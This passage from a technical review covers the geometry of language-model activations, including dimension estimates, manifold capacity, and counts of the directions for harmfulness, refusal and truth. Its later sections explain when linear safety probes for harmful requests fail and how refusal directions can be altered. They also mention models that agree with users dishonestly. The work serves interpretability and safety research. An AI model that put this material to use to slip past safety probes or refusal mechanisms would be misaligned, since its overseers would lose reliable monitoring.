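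Schulte and Rügamer note that each position's state depends on all the positions up to it, but they still apply the theorem to last-token estimates. The theorem does not show that a rising profile is wrong for those estimates. A direct test would be to estimate the dimension of whole prompts at every layer. If that profile also rose, it would have the same problem as the image networks' profiles.

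Even in image networks, a rising estimate can show that the network has amplified variation that was already there. If 100 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and one unit wide, nearest neighbours are typically about five units apart, so the width hardly affects the distances and TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer then stretches the width a thousandfold, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension was 2 all along, but the original width was too small compared with the spacing between points to affect the estimate.

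### Is the true dimension zero?

Another result in the same paper does cover the last token. A language model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so all the prompts can be numbered one by one. Each prompt gives one last-token vector per layer, so those vectors can be numbered too. Any set whose points can be numbered this way has dimension zero, because separate points do not fill even a line. The true dimension of a language model's activations is therefore zero at every layer, and every positive estimate is wrong if it is meant to be the limit as r shrinks to zero.

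The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on the profiles, because the dimension it gives is the same for trained and untrained models, and for ordinary and shuffled text. The same argument would also give digital images a dimension of zero, since they have a finite number of possible pixel values. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because the light a camera records varies smoothly, whereas there is nothing halfway between two words. The distinction is reasonable, but it rests on a view of what the data represent, not on the numbers the network receives.

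A dimension measured at a finite scale can be useful even when its limit at ever smaller scales is zero. In a grid of dots spaced one unit apart on a plane, about 314 dots lie within 10 units of any dot, and about 31,400 lie within 100 units. The number grows a hundredfold when the radius grows tenfold, so the dimension over this range is two. Within half a unit there is only the dot itself, so the dimension is zero, but two is the more useful description for most purposes.

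Language models are usually in the first situation. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts, so neighbours in a sample of 10,000 are much farther apart than the closest possible prompts. The input to the first layer is an exception, because the last token's vector there depends only on the token and its position. All 20-token prompts that end in the same token have the same vector, so some neighbours are at distance zero. A dimension estimate at this layer describes the vocabulary of final tokens more than any surface.

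A finite-scale estimate is most convincing when it is stable over a wide range of distances. Cheng and colleagues chose k, their symbol for the rank of the nearer neighbour, from a range where the estimate levelled off. It was often about 32, and halving or doubling it made little difference. But in high dimensions, a large change in k covers only a small change in distance. The number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^D, where D is the dimension, so a fourfold increase in k doubles the radius in two dimensions but extends it by only about 7% in 20. The stable range therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact choice of k, but not that the activations lie on a 20-dimensional surface.

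### What makes the estimates rise?

To examine how the profiles arise, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, recorded the last token's activation vector at each layer, and applied GRIDE at six scales. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. Over the same layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1.

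If the kth neighbour is 10 units away and the 2kth is 11, the ratio is 1.1 and GRIDE estimates a dimension of about 7. Adding 10 to both distances gives 20 and 21, a ratio of 1.05 and an estimate of about 14. Doubling both distances instead gives 20 and 22, which leaves the ratio and the estimate unchanged.

This last case counts against one of Schulte and Rügamer's explanations. They think the profiles probably arise because the vectors grew longer from layer to layer, much as the distances did. But if all the vectors doubled in length, every distance would double and the estimate would stay the same. To raise the estimate, a layer has to change how the points lie relative to one another. Attention could do this by adding context to the last token. If that context varied in many directions and was unrelated to the existing differences between prompts, it would add a similar amount to every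 squared distance.

Ratios near 1 also don't show that the estimates are wrong, because a high-dimensional cloud produces such ratios. The experiment explains how the estimate rises but doesn't show whether the activations have spread into more directions.

Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, which is the logarithm of effective rank, from centred activations at each layer. This entropy rose and fell with the GRIDE estimates of intrinsic dimension in all three language models they tested, and in several image networks. They therefore propose reading a dimension profile as a description of how evenly variance spreads over linear directions. The participation ratio of Llama 3 is consistent with this proposal, since it also rises towards the middle layers and then falls.

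However, they judged the resemblance by comparing curves, and other results suggest that the two kinds of measure are not interchangeable. In the Pythia experiments with sentence templates, shuffling the words lowered the TwoNN estimate but raised the number of principal directions. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* also found that linear measures of dimension were more weakly related to brain prediction than GRIDE was. Running GRIDE on random points with the same mean and covariance as each layer's activations would help settle the question.

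### What can a profile support?

A profile supports claims about how spread out activations are at a stated scale. For example, with 10,000 short passages and k = 32, the last-token activations of Llama-3-8B are more spread out locally in the middle layers than near the output. Such a claim needs to specify the passages, sample size, token position and k, because changing any of them can change the estimate.

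Comparisons work best when only one thing differs, as in Baroni and colleagues' sentence pairs. Researchers can compare two models in a similar way by using the same text and settings for both. The position of the peak is then more trustworthy than its height, because nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the dimension more as it rises. Cheng and colleagues found that models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, with a correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. But that correlation is based on 15 points from only five models, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a way to rank models.

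A dimension profile can't be used to count the variables that a model represents. An estimate of 20 at some layer doesn't mean that the layer encodes 20 features, and a fall from 20 to 10 doesn't mean that half of them have been discarded. The classifiers that stayed accurate after the peak are evidence against that reading. To find out what a model represents, researchers need to vary a candidate variable and look for its effect, as they did with the character count in the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A profile computed from ordinary text would not indicate that the model represents this count.

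## What does manifold capacity measure, and what has it shown in language models?

Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can separate clouds of activations, one for each category of input. It is the largest number of categories per neuron that such a boundary can separate when each category gets a random label. A dimension profile instead describes how a single cloud spreads out at each layer. Two layers with the same participation ratio (PR) can have very different capacities, because the PR ignores categories.

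### From points to clouds

The idea starts with a result about single points, which Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take P points in N dimensions, give each a label of +1 or −1, and look for a flat boundary through the origin with all the +1 points on one side and all the −1 points on the other. If the points have no special alignment, the share of labellings for which a boundary exists is

[C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)] / 2^(P − 1)

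where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For four points in a plane, this is (1 + 3)/8, or half. The share is exactly half whenever P is 2N, and in high dimensions it changes abruptly around that value. With 100 dimensions, a boundary exists for nearly all labellings of 150 points but for fewer than one in 1,000 labellings of 250. The capacity for points is therefore two per dimension.

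*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) replaced each point with a manifold, the cloud of all activation vectors that one category produces. One manifold might contain a network's responses to dogs in every pose. Each label now applies to a whole manifold, so every point in the dog manifold must fall on the same side of the boundary.

Clouds are harder to separate than points. Suppose each cloud is so large that it fills a flat D-dimensional sheet. A boundary that keeps a whole sheet on one side must run parallel to it, which rules out D dimensions per category and leaves N − PD to separate the P sheets. P is therefore at most 2(N − PD), and the capacity is 2/(1 + 2D), or about 0.095 for ten-dimensional sheets. Real categories have capacities between 2/(1 + 2D) and 2, the capacity for points.

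### Two ways to compute it

Simulation finds the capacity by trial and error:

1. Project all the activations onto n random directions.
2. Give each category a random label and check whether a flat boundary separates the two groups.
3. Repeat with many labellings and record the share that succeed.
4. Adjust n until the share is one half. This n is the critical dimension, and the capacity is P divided by it.

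For example, if 33 categories have a critical dimension of 165, the capacity is 0.2. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) took 20 samples from each category and tested 51 random labellings at each candidate n.

Capacity also has a lower bound that depends on m, the number of samples in each category. If the samples in a category had nothing in common, the P categories would behave like Pm unrelated points, and the capacity would be 2/m. This is 0.1 for 20 samples per category and 0.04 for 50, so capacities are comparable only when they are measured with the same number of samples per category.

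Simulation is slow, and it doesn't explain why a capacity is high or low. The mean-field theory of Chung and colleagues uses methods from statistical physics to replace the trials with an average over one category at a time. A random vector t, with normally distributed components, represents the combined effect of all the other categories on the boundary. The theory looks for the closest vector v that puts the whole category on the correct side:

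1/capacity = average over t of the smallest ‖v − t‖² for which v·s ≥ 0 at every point s in the category

The right-hand side is the number of dimensions that a category uses up. For a category with a single point, t is already on the correct side half the time, and the category uses no dimensions. Otherwise, the number of dimensions used is the square of a normally distributed variable, and this number averages 1. The overall average is 1/2, so the capacity is 2, as Cover found.

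The theory assumes large numbers of neurons and categories, and clouds with random, unrelated positions. Mamou and colleagues report that its predictions closely matched simulated capacities in BERT.

### Radius, dimension and centre correlations

For each random vector t, one point in the category determines how far the boundary has to move. Chung and colleagues call it the anchor point. It changes with t, and it is usually near the edge of the cloud, because a boundary meets the edge first. The spread of the anchor points gives two measures:

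- **Manifold radius (R)** is the typical distance from the category's centre to its anchor points, divided by the distance from the origin to the centre.
- **Manifold dimension (D)** is the average of (t·u)², where u is a unit vector from the centre towards the anchor point, and t here includes only the directions in which the cloud varies.

For a ball, the anchor point always lies in line with t, so the manifold dimension is the ball's ordinary dimension. A third measure, centre correlation, is how strongly the centres of two categories are correlated on average. Categories whose centres point in similar directions are harder to separate under random labels.

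If D is at least about 5 and R√D is well above 1, the capacity is approximately

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

With a radius of 1 and 20 dimensions, this gives a capacity of 0.1, or ten neurons per category. A layer with 4,096 neurons could hold about 410 such categories. A radius of 0.5 and 50 dimensions would give the same capacity, so capacity alone does not determine the dimension.

The formula breaks down for small clouds. With a radius of 0.1 and 20 dimensions it gives about 5, which is above the maximum of 2. A fuller version treats each cloud as a point that the boundary must avoid by a margin:

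1/capacity ≈ average of max(0, z + κ)², where κ = R√D / √(1 + R²)

and z is a normally distributed number with a variance of 1. This gives 1.04 for the small cloud and 0.091 for the example with a radius of 1, so there the simple formula was about 10% too high. Both versions leave out centre correlations.

### How manifold dimension differs from the other dimensions

Manifold dimension can change when a cloud expands evenly around its centre, although the cloud's PR and intrinsic dimension stay the same. Chung and colleagues studied a 200-dimensional ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. Their formulas give the values below, where size is the length of the long axes divided by the distance from the origin to the ellipsoid's centre.

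| Size | Manifold dimension | PR | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 14 | 200 |
| 1 | 19 | 14 | 200 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 | 200 |
| 10 | 192 | 14 | 200 |

When the ellipsoid is small, only its long axes constrain a boundary, and manifold dimension equals the PR. As the ellipsoid grows, its short axes also become long enough to constrain the boundary.

The measures also give different values for curved shapes. A ring that bends evenly through 20 directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a PR of 20. Its manifold dimension is about 6 when the ring is small and approaches 20 as it grows. The "manifold dimension" that a paper reports may therefore be quite different from the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

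### Visual networks and brain recordings

Neuroscientists developed manifold capacity to test the idea that the visual system "untangles" objects, turning overlapping patterns of activity into ones that a flat boundary can separate. In the review *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) describe how Uri Cohen and colleagues tracked object categories through the layers of image-recognition networks. The categories became more separable from layer to layer as the geometry of their clouds changed. A single layer of identical units could improve some geometric properties only by worsening others, but common combinations of layers could improve several at once.

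The original theory assumes that the positions of different categories are unrelated. This fits real categories poorly, since dogs, for example, look more like cats than like lorries. A newer framework, Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency (GLUE), uses the categories' actual positions. It also works with finite numbers of neurons and categories, both of which the original theory treats as infinite, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains. GLUE adds measures of whether different clouds stretch in the same directions and whether one cloud stretches towards the centre of another.

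Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, applied GLUE to image networks trained on ten classes of small photographs. In one network, accuracy soon levelled off, but the geometry went through at least four stages of change. They also trained linear probes to recognise 100 new classes from the networks' last layers. When they set up the original training to change the networks' internal features very strongly, accuracy on the original ten classes held up, but probe accuracy and capacity for the new classes dropped sharply. The cause was a larger radius in one network design and a larger dimension in another.

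The trade-off between radius and dimension appeared in recurrent networks trained on decision tasks. Networks with different starting weights reached about the same capacity, but some had manifolds with a large radius and few dimensions, while others had manifolds with a small radius and many dimensions.

Fewer results come from brains. Chung and Abbott mention promising early results from mouse and macaque visual cortex, and *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied GLUE to recordings from several species and tasks. Noise between trials enlarges every cloud in a brain recording, whereas the size of a cloud in a language model depends almost entirely on which inputs the researcher puts in the category.

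### Parts of speech in BERT

Mamou and colleagues made the first such study of language models based on the transformer, the design nearly all current models use. They examined BERT and four other early models, each with 768 units per layer. Their categories included 80 common words, 33 parts of speech and 61 semantic tags, with 50 samples per category. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so they recorded activations both where a placeholder replaced the word and where the word was visible.

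At hidden positions, capacity for words, parts of speech and semantic tags rose through the layers, while radius, dimension and centre correlation fell. At visible positions, capacity for words fell steeply as the model mixed in information from the surrounding text, while capacity for semantic tags fell only about a tenth as much. Shuffling the labels lowered capacity to about the minimum for samples with nothing in common, which confirms that the higher values reflected real categories.

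The fall in capacity at visible positions seemed to contradict earlier studies, in which linear probes identified parts of speech more accurately from later layers. Mamou and colleagues reproduced both trends by changing only the amount of training data. Linear classifiers trained on 80% of the samples improved from layer to layer, but those trained on 10% got worse. The researchers attributed this difference to the clouds becoming more tangled overall while the different uses of each word moved apart. A probe with enough examples can learn these finer distinctions.

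They tested the explanation with 25 ambiguous words, such as "cut" and "back", that can each be at least three parts of speech. The capacity for parts of speech rose through the layers for these words, whereas it fell for an ordinary sample. Changing the choice of words reversed the result, as it did for nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B.

They also tracked capacity while training BERT to label parts of speech. Over 50 updates, capacity rose from 0.090 to 0.236, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.87. The correlation between them was 0.93, but it comes from only five checkpoints, and the two rose at different rates. In the first ten updates, F1 rose to 0.34 while capacity rose by only about 10%.

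### Prompts that change the answer but not the capacity

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, used capacity to study how a prompt prepares a model for a task. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences that each combined one of five emotions, one of five topics and one of five intents, such as humour or sarcasm. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B classify 500 of these sentences, 100 per category. Some prompts named the possible categories, and others gave one to 40 worked examples. They repeated the work on a smaller Gemma 2 model and on two public datasets.

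When activations were averaged over the tokens of the sentence, worked examples made them more separable in the early and middle layers, while instructions had little effect. At the last token, both kinds of prompt raised capacity, and examples raised it more. Instructions still gave better accuracy than five or fewer examples, even though the examples made the categories more separable.

With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the prompt contained. Capacity at the last layer hardly changed, and even the worst prompts produced a higher capacity than the instructions did. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the model had separated the emotions but its output step failed to use the separation. Accuracy could be worse than guessing among the five categories because they counted any other word as an error.

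This explanation is plausible but not yet confirmed. BERT's F1 score rose by 0.30 while its capacity barely changed, so a steady capacity does not prove that the activations were equally good. Training a new linear classifier on the last-token activations from the best and worst prompts would test the explanation directly. If the classifier worked equally well on both, the problem would be in the output step. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest this comparison for future work.

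They also measured the capacity for one task while prompting for another. Examples of topic classification, for instance, made emotions more separable in earlier layers. In the last layers, adding examples of an unrelated task lowered capacity, which may mean the model discards distinctions it does not need for its answer. The PR of the clouds fell in both cases, so dimension could not explain the difference, which came from how the clouds were arranged relative to one another.

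*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reaches a compatible result without using capacity. It tested how much of a prompt's effect geometric transformations of the activations could reproduce in three language models and three models that also process images. Shifting and rotating the activations helped reproduce the model's behaviour under the new prompt, but only a transformation that could also stretch and mix dimensions came close to reproducing the arrangement of the categories.

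### Capacity during step-by-step reasoning

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked capacity over time instead of across layers. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a small open model, 256 logical expressions with up to 31 operations, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The model evaluated each expression one operation at a time in a fixed written format. It got 99% of the final answers right, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

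The fixed format let the researchers compare the same step across all 256 expressions. For each operation, they divided the activations by whether its correct result was true or false, then measured how separable the two groups were at every step. They found the critical dimension for the correct labels, whereas ordinary capacity uses random ones. With two groups, the capacity is 2 divided by the critical dimension.

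An operation's capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell back almost to its baseline. It rose again, but by less, when a later operation needed that result. A linear probe could still read the result with more than 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Both measures of dimension, the PR and the TwoNN estimate, stayed near 10 throughout.

The capacity for the earlier results rose as the model combined them even when the prompt made it replace its working with asterisks, so the rises did not depend on the model writing the values down. The same pattern appeared in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task where the model read a description of an applicant and decided whether the person met a list of criteria.

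Chun, Polo and Chung take high probe accuracy to mean that the model has retained a result, and high capacity to mean that the result is ready for use. They suggest that the model makes only a few results separable at a time to save space in the residual stream. The timing fits their reading of capacity as readiness, but the argument about space is weaker, because 31 true-or-false results need at most 31 directions and the residual stream of a model this size has thousands.

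Capacity can also fall while the result itself stays the same. Suppose the result moves the activations one unit up or down along a single direction, and unrelated variation fills a ball of radius 0.5 in 20 other directions. The critical dimension is about 5 and the capacity is about 0.4. If the radius grows to 2, the critical dimension rises to about 16 and the capacity drops to about 0.12. A probe along the result's direction recovers the result perfectly in both cases. To find out whether the model needs the high capacity, researchers would have to reduce it by editing the activations and see whether the next operation went wrong.

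### What capacity can miss

Measuring capacity requires category labels, so it cannot reveal a kind of harmful request that nobody has labelled. A labelled category can also go unnoticed if it is one of many, because overall capacity depends on the average number of dimensions each category uses. Suppose 99 categories use five dimensions each and one badly tangled category uses 50. The average is 5.45 and the capacity is 0.18, compared with 0.20 if all 100 used five. Reporting each category's contribution would reveal the tangled category.

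If the rare category has only five samples, it could also look easier to separate than the others, because even five unrelated points would have a capacity of 0.4. A set of harmful prompts built from one template would have a misleadingly high capacity too, because its activations would form a small cloud.

Random labelling assigns each label to about half the categories, but harmful requests are usually a small minority. Chung and colleagues note that capacity for single points rises greatly when one label is rare, growing roughly as 1/(f |ln f|), where f is the share of points with that label. Large clouds lose this advantage because the boundary must still avoid their full width. Kirsanov and colleagues define capacity with labellings that separate one category from the other four, so their values are not directly comparable with those from balanced random labels.

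Ordinary capacity also assumes a single flat boundary. A model might represent two properties of a request, each either present or absent, as the four corners of a square. If a request is harmful when exactly one property is present, the harmful corners are diagonally opposite each other, and no flat boundary can separate them from the harmless ones. A readout that first checks one property can separate them by using a different flat boundary depending on whether that property is present. *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2024) extends the theory to such nonlinear readouts, which use context to choose among boundaries. A layer with a low linear capacity may therefore still hold information in a form that later layers can use.

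### Does high capacity mean that a safety probe will work?

A probe for harmfulness has to get one particular labelling right, while capacity is an average over many labellings. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) draws a similar contrast between GLUE, which measures how separable the categories are across many random projections, and the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the best boundary using every available dimension.

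A probe can separate two classes perfectly even where capacity is low. Suppose ten kinds of request lie along a line from least to most harmful. One cut separates the harmful kinds from the harmless ones, but moving the cut and swapping the labels on its two sides can produce only 20 of the 1,024 possible labellings. The harmful kinds are easy to separate because they lie together, and random labels ignore that grouping.

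A probe can also fail when capacity is high. High capacity means that suitable boundaries exist for the samples measured, but a deployed probe uses one boundary that its developers fitted earlier. If Kirsanov and colleagues are right about the worst prompts, Llama's output step is a fixed readout that failed even though the categories were well separated. A new prompt format or further training could cause the same problem for a probe by moving the activations relative to its boundary.

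Capacity also counts a labelling as separable only if every sample falls on the correct side, so one mislabelled prompt can lower it considerably, even though a probe that is right 99% of the time may still be useful. Nor does capacity give the rate of false alarms, which matters a great deal when nearly all requests are harmless.

Other work more directly addresses how well a readout will perform on new data. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes a theory by Albert Wakhloo, William Slatton and SueYeon Chung that links the geometry of neural activity to generalisation. According to The Transmitter's *Error equation predicts brain's ability to generalize*, four geometric measurements capture how well brains and artificial networks apply what they have learned to new problems.

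Accuracy on new prompts is better evidence of how well a particular safety probe works than any capacity measurement. Capacity is more useful for finding out why a probe has failed. On the kind of prompts where the probe fails, a researcher can measure the critical dimension for the actual harmful and harmless labels, as Chun, Polo and Chung did for true and false. If the two classes are still easy to separate there, a new linear probe on the same layer will probably work. Otherwise, a different layer or a nonlinear probe may be better.

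## How many dimensions do harmfulness, refusal and truthfulness occupy?

This question can refer to the dimension of a class of activations, such as those for harmful prompts, or to the number of directions that separate that class from another. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts vary in the same 50 directions, with a variance of 1 along each, and the centres of the two classes are four units apart along one of them. Each class has a participation ratio (PR) of 50, but a linear probe along the single direction between the centres classifies about 98% of prompts correctly. Pooling the classes gives a PR of about 39, because the gap between the centres adds variance to one direction.

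Two classes can also differ in dimension without being linearly separable. If harmful activations spread evenly over 20 directions and harmless ones over 50, but both had the same centre, a linear probe would score a harmful prompt above a harmless one only half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing, whereas a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Most work on safety-relevant properties counts directions, and little of it estimates the dimension of a class.

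### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm, such as employment scams, weapons or racial hatred. They trained each probe to distinguish 10 questions about one kind of harm from 10 prompts in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A probe's weights form a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, so each layer gave 55 directions.

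To measure how many dimensions these directions span, they put them in a matrix, computed its singular values σ, and found the smallest K for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

This is the variance cutoff applied to probes instead of activations, without centring. They call K the effective rank, a third meaning of the term. At τ = 0.95, K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. They conclude that harmfulness occupies a low-rank subspace with one dominant direction. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave a similar result, but only at lower values of τ.

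Shah and colleagues did not compare their result with random directions, but the comparison is easy to calculate. In 4,096 dimensions, 55 random directions are almost perpendicular. The sampling law gives 1/PR ≈ 1/55 + 1/4,096, so the random directions have a PR of about 54 and a K of about 52. In the real layers, the top direction holds at least 95% of the total, so the PR is at most 1/0.95², or about 1.1. Chance cannot explain such a low value, so the probes must have something in common.

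The probe directions could have something in common even if the kinds of harm did not. Suppose the centres of the 55 harmful classes lie in unrelated directions from the overall average, at the same distance from it as the harmless centre. If every probe uses the same harmless prompts, each probe direction runs from the same harmless centre to a different harmful one. Any two of these directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 because they share a starting point.

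| 55 directions | Share of the top direction | PR | K at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 2% | 54 | 52 |
| Unrelated harms, same harmless prompts | 51% | 3.8 | About 50 |
| Shah and colleagues, nearly all layers | At least 95% | At most 1.1 | 1 |

A shared set of harmless prompts would therefore account for much of the fall in PR but not all of it. To reach a share of 95%, about 95% of each direction's squared length has to come from a common component. That component could be harmfulness or any other difference between the two collections of prompts. The work on dataset confounds found that many harmful benchmarks can be distinguished from ordinary prompts using simple word counts. A better null model would replace the harmful questions with harmless ones in the same style on 55 topics. If K were still 1, the dominant direction would reflect the source of the prompts.

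Some other results suggest that the 55 probes learned much the same thing. When Shah and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance. A probe for weapons and a probe for data theft, taken from different layers, shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same sources, but a detector that combined them averaged only 65% on other harmful prompts and school mathematics problems.

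Even when K = 1, more than one direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, they trained new probes, which still averaged about 87%. K = 1 is therefore better read as describing what the 55 probes share than as the dimension of harmfulness.

### Three ways to count refusal directions

Studies seem to disagree about how many directions refusal involves. Arditi and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found that a single direction was enough to influence whether a model refuses. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds one direction for refusing harmful requests that is consistent across tasks. But Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions, and cones of directions with up to five dimensions.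 A cone contains every combination of its basic directions with no negative weights.

Both findings can be right because they are counts of different things. Suppose a later layer adds a and b, the activations along two perpendicular directions, and the sum r = a + b determines how likely the model is to refuse.

- **Enough to influence:** one direction, because changing either a or b changes r.
- **Present in the representation:** two directions, because a and b both carry information about refusal.
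- **Independent of each other:** one mechanism, because a and b affect refusal only through r.

Any mixture of a and b with nonnegative weights also raises r, so this model has a two-dimensional cone even though one number controls its refusals. A five-dimensional cone is therefore not evidence of five mechanisms. Perpendicular directions don't establish separate mechanisms either, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that such directions can still affect each other in later layers. Some of the directions they found passed a stricter test of independence, which is better evidence for more than one mechanism.

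Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including safety refusals and replies to requests that lack necessary information. They defined a direction for each kind as the difference between the average activations for prompts that call for a refusal and for harmless prompts. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but all 11 had much the same effect on how often the model refused. If every cosine were 0.5, the 11 directions would have a PR of about 3.1, or about three dimensions by this measure, though any one direction is enough to influence refusal.

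Most of these directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts, so unrelated kinds of refusal could also have cosines of about 0.5. The typical cosine therefore doesn't show whether the kinds share a refusal component. The differences among the cosines are more informative. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for replies to incomplete or unsupported requests. Each average came from only 32 prompts, although Joad and colleagues checked its stability with separate samples where they had enough data.

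The dimensions of harmfulness and refusal also need to be counted separately. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found different directions for the two, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

### The local dimension of right and wrong answers

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, an early attempt to connect dimension with truthfulness, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) estimated the dimension around each answer rather than looking for directions. They expected wrong answers to have a higher dimension because such answers combine a human-written prompt with text that is less like natural language.

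They had Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. For each answer, they took the last token's activation vector from a middle layer and estimated the local dimension by applying the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) to the vector's 500 nearest neighbours. Correct answers had lower estimates. For the smaller model, the estimate separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.737, or 0.746 with a correction for uneven density. The best alternative, which measured how much repeated answers varied in meaning, reached 0.694, and a trained classifier reached 0.614.

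The estimate was a useful predictor at the time, but it may not have measured a local dimension. MLE assumes constant density out to the last neighbour, and 500 neighbours are a quarter of the dataset. An answer far from the rest gets a high estimate whatever the true dimension. For example, if all the points lie on a line and the neighbours of one point are spread evenly between 9 and 11 units away, MLE gives about 10 for that point instead of 1. Wrong answers could have had higher estimates just because they were far from the other answers. Comparing the estimate with the distance to the 500th neighbour would test this.

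Answer length could also cause the difference in dimension between right and wrong answers. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and a long answer can fail that test even if it contains the right name. Matching right and wrong answers by length would show whether the difference remains.

### Do truth directions transfer?

Most later work trains a probe to separate true from false statements and tests it on a different dataset. A probe that relies on the wording of its training data should fail when the wording changes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses this idea to re-examine a well-known study by Marks and Tegmark, whose probes were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested on Spanish–English translations. The published probes scored 0.97 on the translations. A classifier with access only to the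 words scored 0.49, where guessing gives 0.50, so wording doesn't explain this transfer.

Other datasets give the opposite result. *The Confidence Manifold* trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, the AUROCs were 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes tended to rank the answers in the wrong order. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction. Training on several datasets together raised transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in three of the instruction-tuned models, but by at most about five in the GPT-2 models.

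Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work for only one. They built five sets of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The ethics set had about 4,000 statements, and the others had about 1,200 each. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

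The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two other kinds of dishonesty. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. But a single probe trained on all the data worked well on every set. Poor transfer therefore doesn't rule out a common direction, because a probe trained on one dataset can mix common directions with narrower ones.

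The researchers also extracted directions one at a time, by training a probe, removing its direction and training another. This gave five directions that worked across all the datasets, nine that worked across some of them, and four more for each individual dataset. These numbers depend partly on where the researchers stopped, so their total is not the dimension of truth. The experiment does show that broad and narrow directions exist in the same layer, but not whether the broad ones also control the model's answers.

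Ordinary cosines turned out to be a poor guide to transfer. Ying and colleagues replaced them with a version that weights each direction by its variance in the test data. For probe weights w_A and w_B and test covariance Σ, it is

w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that their outputs are opposed. Their cosine weighted by variance is 0.83, because the probes have the same weight along the direction in which the activations vary most. The effective dimension of the test activations was below 100 in a space of 8,192, so an ordinary cosine can depend heavily on thousands of directions along which the activations barely vary.

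The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that dataset and is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires a probe for the new dataset, so it is more useful for explaining why transfer failed than for predicting whether it will.

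Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions depend on the layer, the type and difficulty of the task, and the instructions in the prompt. They appeared in earlier layers for facts than for reasoning. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a full linear probe with a single fixed axis in small language models. The gap between them widens as the share of facts the model cannot produce grows. Two datasets could therefore give different numbers of truth dimensions just because one contains more obscure facts.

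### From one deception direction to nearly 100

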